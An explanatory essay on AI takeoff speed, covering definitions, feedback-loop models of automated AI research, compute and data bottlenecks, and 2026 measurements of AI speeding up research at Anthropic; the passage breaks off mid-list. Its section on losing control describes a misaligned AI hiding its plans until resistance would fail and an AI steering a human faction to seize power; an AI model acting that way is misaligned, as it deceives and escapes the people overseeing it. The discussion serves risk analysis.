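# Takeoff speed and whether AI development could get out of control

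## What is takeoff speed, and what would count as losing control?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than they are, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The speed matters because it limits how much time people have to find and fix faults in AI systems and to agree on rules for whoever controls them. Researchers disagree widely about how fast a takeoff would be, though part of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

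The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity*, including Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Alan Turing had voiced a similar worry in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Turing thought machines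 would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and that people should expect them to take control.

Good's argument is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't establish how fast it would happen. It might take a weekend or forty years, depending largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

### Timelines, speed, continuity and the number of actors

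Takeoff speed is how fast things move after AI reaches a given level, while a timeline is how long it will take to reach that level. Someone can expect human-level AI next year followed by a twenty-year climb beyond it, or human-level AI in 2060 followed by a one-month climb. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, argues that much of the remaining dispute about danger is about takeoff speed. Many people who are not very worried now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within a few years, but they expect it to change the physical world slowly. These forecasts are hard to compare because, Cotra observes, people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind, and measuring from a lower starting level makes the takeoff look longer.

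Better definitions would not end the argument about takeoff speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. It treats the speed of capability gains as a separate dispute from how far current methods can go and how quickly society adopts the results. It finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

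It is also unclear whether a slow takeoff means a later one. Cotra thinks it probably does. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* raises the opposite possibility. If weaker systems are already useful enough to speed up the economy and research, the change starts earlier and may also finish earlier.

Continuity describes whether capability rises in small steps or in a large jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump, with improvement much quicker than the previous trend would imply. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one plots. Cotra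 notes that the abilities of AI systems could rise rapidly but smoothly over several years while physical technology barely moves and then leaps. People outside the AI companies would then experience a jump that people inside had seen coming.

A takeoff can be unipolar, with one actor holding the most powerful AI, or multipolar, with several actors holding it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, says a fast takeoff is more likely to be unipolar because the first system to improve quickly could get far ahead of the others. But a fast takeoff could still be multipolar. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue Matthew Barnett compiled in 2020, summarises the economist Robin Hanson's argument that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, yet no single project would pull away from the others.

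### Four measures of speed

The most common measure of takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, distinguishes slow, moderate and fast takeoffs, with a moderate one lasting months or years. Katja Grace sets out these classes in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing in the same year for the Global Priorities Project, used a single dividing line instead. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed using the world economy as the measure. A newer approach estimates how many years of ordinary AI progress would fit into one calendar year. Tom Davidson uses it in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which is about a period when AI systems speed up AI progress by improving algorithms and data.

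| Measure | What it counts | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock times | Time from human-level AI to AI vastly beyond all of humanity's combined intellect | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's clock times | Time from near human-level AI to AI far beyond people in almost all areas, or to AI doing almost all productive work | Days to months | Years or decades |
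| Christiano's economic test | Growth of world output | Output doubles in one year before any complete four-year doubling | A complete four-year doubling comes first |
| Forethought's compression test | Years of AI progress, at recent rates, within one calendar year | No fixed line; its thresholds are 3 and 10 years | No fixed line; 1 would mean no acceleration |

Among the cases that now look most relevant, Bostrom would call takeoffs of nine months and five years both moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. In a rough modern usage, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one lasts several years or more. Any such scheme needs a starting point, which is hard to set because AI systems reach human level in different skills at different times. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scheme also leaves the end point unclear. It could be when AI is able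 to do almost all productive work or when firms actually hand that work over, which could be years later.

Calendar time also doesn't show how much work people get done during a takeoff. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* describes a scenario in which tools make every computer scientist 100 times as effective. They could then do 300 days of work in three, and people might keep control of a transition that looks hopelessly short. The essay therefore proposes measuring takeoff by the useful safety work done during it. This is closer to what matters, but nobody knows how to count that work or how much of it would be enough.

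Christiano's test is useful because anyone with output figures can check it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives the full wording: a slow takeoff will have "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does. The test also allows for no takeoff at all, in which case output never doubles within a year.

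Its weakness is that output measures AI's abilities only indirectly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may advance gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 0.0015% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output rises by only a little over a quarter in four years, then doubles in the fifth. The economic test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though the technology followed a steady curve.

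Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, has a deeper objection to the economic test. The date that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and it could come years before growth picks up. Speeding up the whole world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, and it requires AI cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. Winning a political struggle might take only a few very capable systems, even if they were extremely expensive to run. Kokotajlo cites colonial conquest as a precedent, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not really accelerate until about 1850. Kokotajlo claims only that output is a poor guide to when the point of no return comes, not that it must come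 before growth accelerates. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case the economic test would never detect a takeoff.

The compression test avoids this lag because it measures AI progress directly. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, first estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then how much AI would speed up the research at each stage. If people alone would need ten years and AI made the work twenty times faster throughout, it would take six months. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten years into the same period.

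But the size of a year of progress at "recent rates" depends on when one measures those rates. If progress has been speeding up, a year of it is a bigger step than it used to be. The test also doesn't measure how much the progress adds to the power to act in the world. Ten years of improvement on research tasks might increase that power modestly or enormously. For this reason, Cotra prefers to count years of progress in physical technology, though that brings back some of the delay in the economic measure. No single measure is enough. For questions of control, the compression test gives the earliest signal, and the economic test gives the firmest record after the fact.

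### How quick a slow takeoff can be

Under all of these definitions, even a "slow" takeoff is fast. For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year. At the familiar rate of 3%, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and CeSIA repeats the comparison. At that speed, a transformation that took roughly a century would take between one and ten years.

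AI Impacts looked for past periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, based on thinner records, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy instead measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. People called this a slow takeoff, though it would fit inside one American presidential term. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that changes at such a pace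 would come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

### Three ways to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems or their development. It could happen in at least three ways, only one of which resembles the AI rebellions in fiction.

One way to lose control is to build systems that people cannot correct. The root cause is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bostrom describes a system whose final goal is to please its sponsor, and which finds that the surest way is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". Such a system has reason to hide its plan until it is strong enough that resistance would fail. A clumsier system might show its aims early and do limited damage. That would be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a danger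 before it becomes catastrophic. A warning shot helps only if people recognise it and still have time to act, which is one reason takeoff speed matters.

Control could also be lost through competition that nobody can halt, even if no one intends harm and every AI system does roughly what its owner asks. When several companies or states have comparable AI, each fears falling behind, and CeSIA expects this pressure to push them to deploy quickly and cut corners on safety. Any of them could stop, but stopping alone would give a rival the lead. A comment beneath *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* argues that even if the competing systems respected property and other rights, they would put all available resources into competing, leaving little for people. The comment offers no evidence for this, and its reasoning assumes that no treaty or law ever interrupts the race.

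The remaining way to lose control is capture by a small group. The AI obeys a few people, and everybody else loses the power to correct or stop it. The group would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others. The lead required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. In the discussion beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offers the United States in 1945 as a near example, since it alone had atomic bombs. Grace replies that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard. Takeoff speed matters because it affects how large a lead becomes. If a six-month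 lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, as Cotra puts it, the leader can probably impose its will on everyone, but it probably cannot if its weapons are only six months ahead.

Uncorrectable systems and unstoppable competition are cases of intrinsic instability, in which AI development escapes control through its own dynamics even though nobody intends harm. Capture is a case of misuse, or deliberate harm by people who command powerful AI. Misuse also includes harm that doesn't involve taking control of anything, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

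Two thought experiments help to tell these dangers apart. If everyone who commands powerful AI had good intentions, whatever danger remained would be intrinsic instability. If every system did exactly what its commanders wanted, there would be no misalignment, but the danger of misuse would remain. The danger from competition could remain even if both conditions held, because well-meaning rivals with systems that obey them may still be unable to stop competing.

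Real cases will often be mixed. A government that fears a hostile state would misuse the technology may race ahead and accept risks it would otherwise refuse, which creates instability. A company may dismiss the warnings and deploy a dangerous system for profit, which is reckless but not malicious. Kokotajlo describes the hardest case to classify in the discussion beneath Grace's post. An AI takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. That faction's leaders would believe they were using the AI to seize power, and would discover only after winning that it had been using them.

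## What would make a takeoff fast or slow?

The speed of a takeoff depends mostly on how much AI contributes to building better AI. Many technologies help improve themselves a little, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. AI could go further and do all the work of the researchers who improve it. The research workforce would then grow whenever the software got better, and progress would speed up unless the remaining problems got harder faster than the workforce grew.

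### How better AI builds better AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI, because a company can use improved software almost immediately, while better chips have to be manufactured first. Most analyses of a fast takeoff therefore hold computing power, or compute, fixed and examine how much AI could improve through software alone.

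A weak version of the loop already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms which cut the training time of language models by 1%. The next model then takes slightly less compute to train, which leaves slightly more for research. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but people still direct the research, and the number of people doing so grows slowly.

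Full automation would remove that limit. Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, which may be wrong. It also doesn't measure how much the researchers would achieve. Twenty million of them would duplicate each other's work, compete for the same machines and use up the easy ideas.

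### The standard model

To work out which effect wins, researchers have borrowed a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of compute can do, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year if β is zero, and by a shrinking percentage if β is above zero.

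As long as people do the research, L is simply the number of people. Once AI does all of it, L becomes the compute available for research, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. Researchers usually express the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

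Suppose that λ is 1, compute is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If r is 1.5, then β is 2/3 and λ−β is 1/3, so each doubling makes progress 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times faster. The second doubling takes a little over three months and the tenth takes two weeks. A small change in r makes a large difference:

| r | β | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
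|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer than the one before | About 8 years | Less than a fifth of the starting pace |
| 1 | 1 | Always 4 months | 40 months | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 21% shorter than the one before | About 17 months | Ten times the starting pace |

In all three cases software ends up about a thousand times more efficient, so even returns below 1 could produce a slow takeoff. They could also produce a short burst of progress that then fades, because replacing thousands of people with millions of automated researchers would raise L all at once.

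From here on, r means the ratio λ/β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. For example, an r of 1.5 in the table would be 1.33 in Ord's notation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same threshold in a way that makes weak points easier to see. It describes each step of the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and multiplies these elasticities to get the loop's strength, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. Elasticities can also change over time, so an acceleration can start and then stall. On the paper's rough calibration, a one-unit gain on an index of AI capability now raises research productivity by about 9%, and it would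 have to raise it by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The usual way to estimate r is to compare past progress with the effort behind it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs, the returns look strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

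*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) applies this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. It measures research effort by the number of published papers, and results by existing estimates of software progress. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, while the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

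Chan and colleagues average these estimates and calculate what would follow if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. But their average value for λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves regard values above 1 as unrealistic. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same increases the 17 months to about 23, so this flaw has only a modest effect on the result.

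The choice of data matters more. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022, which gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This is probably too low, because AI companies also draw on academic research, where staff and compute have likely grown more slowly. But estimates of r can also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some apparent software progress depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might not have found such improvements or benefited from them.

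Another problem with the model is that when A rises, the same compute can run more copies of a researcher, but the copies need not be any smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, which is hard to believe. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, then making AI more efficient achieves less than the model implies and making it smarter achieves more. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers r, because intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency.

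The historical estimates therefore leave an acceleration possible but don't make it likely, and they support it much less once compute is included. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to research and labour for one-third. In a software-only takeoff, only the labour part grows. Under a middling assumption about how well labour can replace compute, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The range from 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

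### What could slow the loop

**Compute for experiments.** Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the machines that a few thousand people use now. They might need less compute each, since a better researcher can choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output even when compute is fixed. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits output, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

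The ceiling on the pace of software progress can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which would fit a year's work into less than two weeks. If σ were 0.5, and compute and labour had equal weight, the same formula implies that the pace could only double.

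Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that labour and compute easily replace each other. But the leading models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the scale of the leading models, instead of raw compute, σ was about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

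Both results rest on the same 27 observations, one for each company and year. Since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. So we can't tell from the data whether limited compute would stop an explosion. Much depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but nobody knows how far this will go. Ho and Whitfill suggest a direct test that would assign researchers compute budgets at random and compare how much they discover with each budget.

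**Data.** The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Recent advances in mathematics and coding have instead relied on models attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research well because a system can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less, since the answer may depend on a slow and expensive experiment. A data shortage might therefore allow AI to keep improving AI research but limit the gains in its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case in which AI rapidly improves at optimising AI research benchmarks while its broader, economically useful abilities improve much more slowly.

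Tasks that resist automation could slow a takeoff. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times faster. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. One of the last tasks left to people may be research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Because the limit rises as automation spreads, a lot depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. Using a mathematical model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that there is no empirical data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

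**Time.** Some work takes weeks no matter how many researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, although the standard model implies that they could. Companies can save time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either would save.

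The model already includes ordinary diminishing returns, as β. They are strong in other fields, such as farming, drug development and computer hardware, which have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Full automation might still overcome them because the workforce would grow so quickly. Chan and colleagues expect the number of automated researchers to grow a hundredfold in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

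### Why the length of each round matters

When r is 1.5, the doublings in the worked example get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. On a graph, efficiency would climb ever more steeply towards a vertical line, or asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects efficiency to become infinite. Ord shows that the asymptote depends on the equation's hidden assumption that every improvement feeds back into research at once.

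In practice, the loop proceeds in rounds. An AI system helps design a successor, which the company trains and tests before putting it to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, even a minute, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the improvements become.

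Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds and the improvements add up without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet the condition on time because they total two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink only at this slower rate, there is no asymptote even if each improvement is far larger than all the previous ones. If they shrink slightly faster, there can be an asymptote even if the improvements keep getting smaller.

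A thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, shows how progress can explode when each round of improvement takes less time than the last. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and speeds double after two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chip development would quickly break this pattern, because each generation of chips has needed more labour and money than the last, and a factory takes time to produce a new design.

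Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the main phase of a model's training takes months. AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, those revisions soon stop helping. Each kind of improvement probably has a minimum time.

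This leads Ord to expect an explosion in phases. Progress begins at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate itself rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth settles at a new, much higher steady rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. The available data, the type of algorithm or the hardware might set that ceiling, and it could lie far below the best intelligence that physics allows. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect friction to bend explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they consider the point where this happens unknown.

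A takeoff can be fast even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord stresses that this alone could be dangerous. For forecasting, the theorem means that rising growth rates are weaker evidence of an asymptote than they seem. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but if the pattern continued it would never reach an asymptote. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude one. Ord also suggests that companies report their generation times, because it helps to know how far the rounds can shrink.

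### The slower route through chips, robots and factories

Holding compute fixed is a reasonable simplification for a takeoff that lasts months, but not for one that lasts years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Genewein and colleagues combine the long-run trends for the whole field. Each year, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. Together these make the effective supply of compute grow roughly tenfold a year, before counting any acceleration from AI. Such growth would ease a shortage of compute for experiments, though it may run into limits on electricity and capital.

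AI could also make the hardware supply grow faster. It already helps design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers. Robots could then take over work in chip factories and eventually build the mines, power stations and factories needed to make more robots. Forethought calls rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. AI also raises economic output, which creates another feedback loop because some of the extra output pays for more research and compute.

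These loops are slow because each round involves construction and manufacturing. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software. But they can reinforce the software loop. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops are strong enough in combination, even if no single loop passes the threshold alone. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated but only 5% of work in other sectors is automated. Ord's theorem is especially relevant here because factories have long generation times, so the six years are better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date.

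Rapid progress could come first from software and then from hardware. Software might improve rapidly for several months, then stall for lack of compute to test new ideas. Progress would resume as new chips arrived, perhaps faster than before, since the AI designing the chips and running the factories would be much better than the AI that started the process. So a software r below 1 would rule out an explosion from software alone, but not a takeoff over several years.

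## How fast is AI progress accelerating now?

Historical data leave the strength of the feedback loop uncertain, but more direct evidence has been available since mid-2026. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how they use AI in their own research, and Anthropic let outside evaluators examine its internal records. The best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. However, this estimate covers only one company, and most of the evidence behind it is confidential.

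### How much research AI does inside the companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's AI, Claude, did 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision from people, up from 1% in March. These are Anthropic's own numbers, and the share can rise without people doing any less, because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) may add work that nobody would have bothered with before. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

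OpenAI's researchers are also using much more AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a graph OpenAI published that token spending per researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August. By then it had reached $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. The true cost to OpenAI may be far lower, and spending doesn't measure how much useful research the tokens produced.

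METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around September 2027. However, a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR can check the answers to its tasks, unlike those to much real research, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can stand in for an employee for three days.

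### METR's investigation of Anthropic

AI could do a growing share of research without better models arriving any sooner, so METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news article about the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

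METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On the compression test, METR's central estimate of 1.9 means about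 two years of progress in one year, short of Forethought's lower threshold of three.

AI's contribution to this speed-up is harder to estimate. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like reasoning can speed up progress without any feedback loop. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration.

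The 80% is a careful judgement by people who saw the data, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public graph can also be read in other ways. dprkay fits it with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The error bars are large, dprkay warns, and the index might favour straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do. dprkay still reaches a conclusion close to METR's, that the pace is now about double the old rate but was more like 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes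 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could be explained by one jump and no lasting change in speed, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. A private version put the central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

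### Faster coding, more productive researchers and faster progress

Some Anthropic employees say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. This is compatible with the pace of AI progress only doubling, because an employee's productivity and the overall pace of progress are different measures.

Code output is the easiest to count. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. That doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive, since research also involves choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. Kwa (2026) still infers from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researcher productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good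 and as concise as the old.

Researcher productivity is harder to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, in which a fourfold gain would make a company indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the essay, it was very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were providing a gain that large at the time.

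Overall progress rises by much less than researcher productivity, because researchers are only one of its inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to the gain in productivity that it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

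1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute is no more plentiful than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
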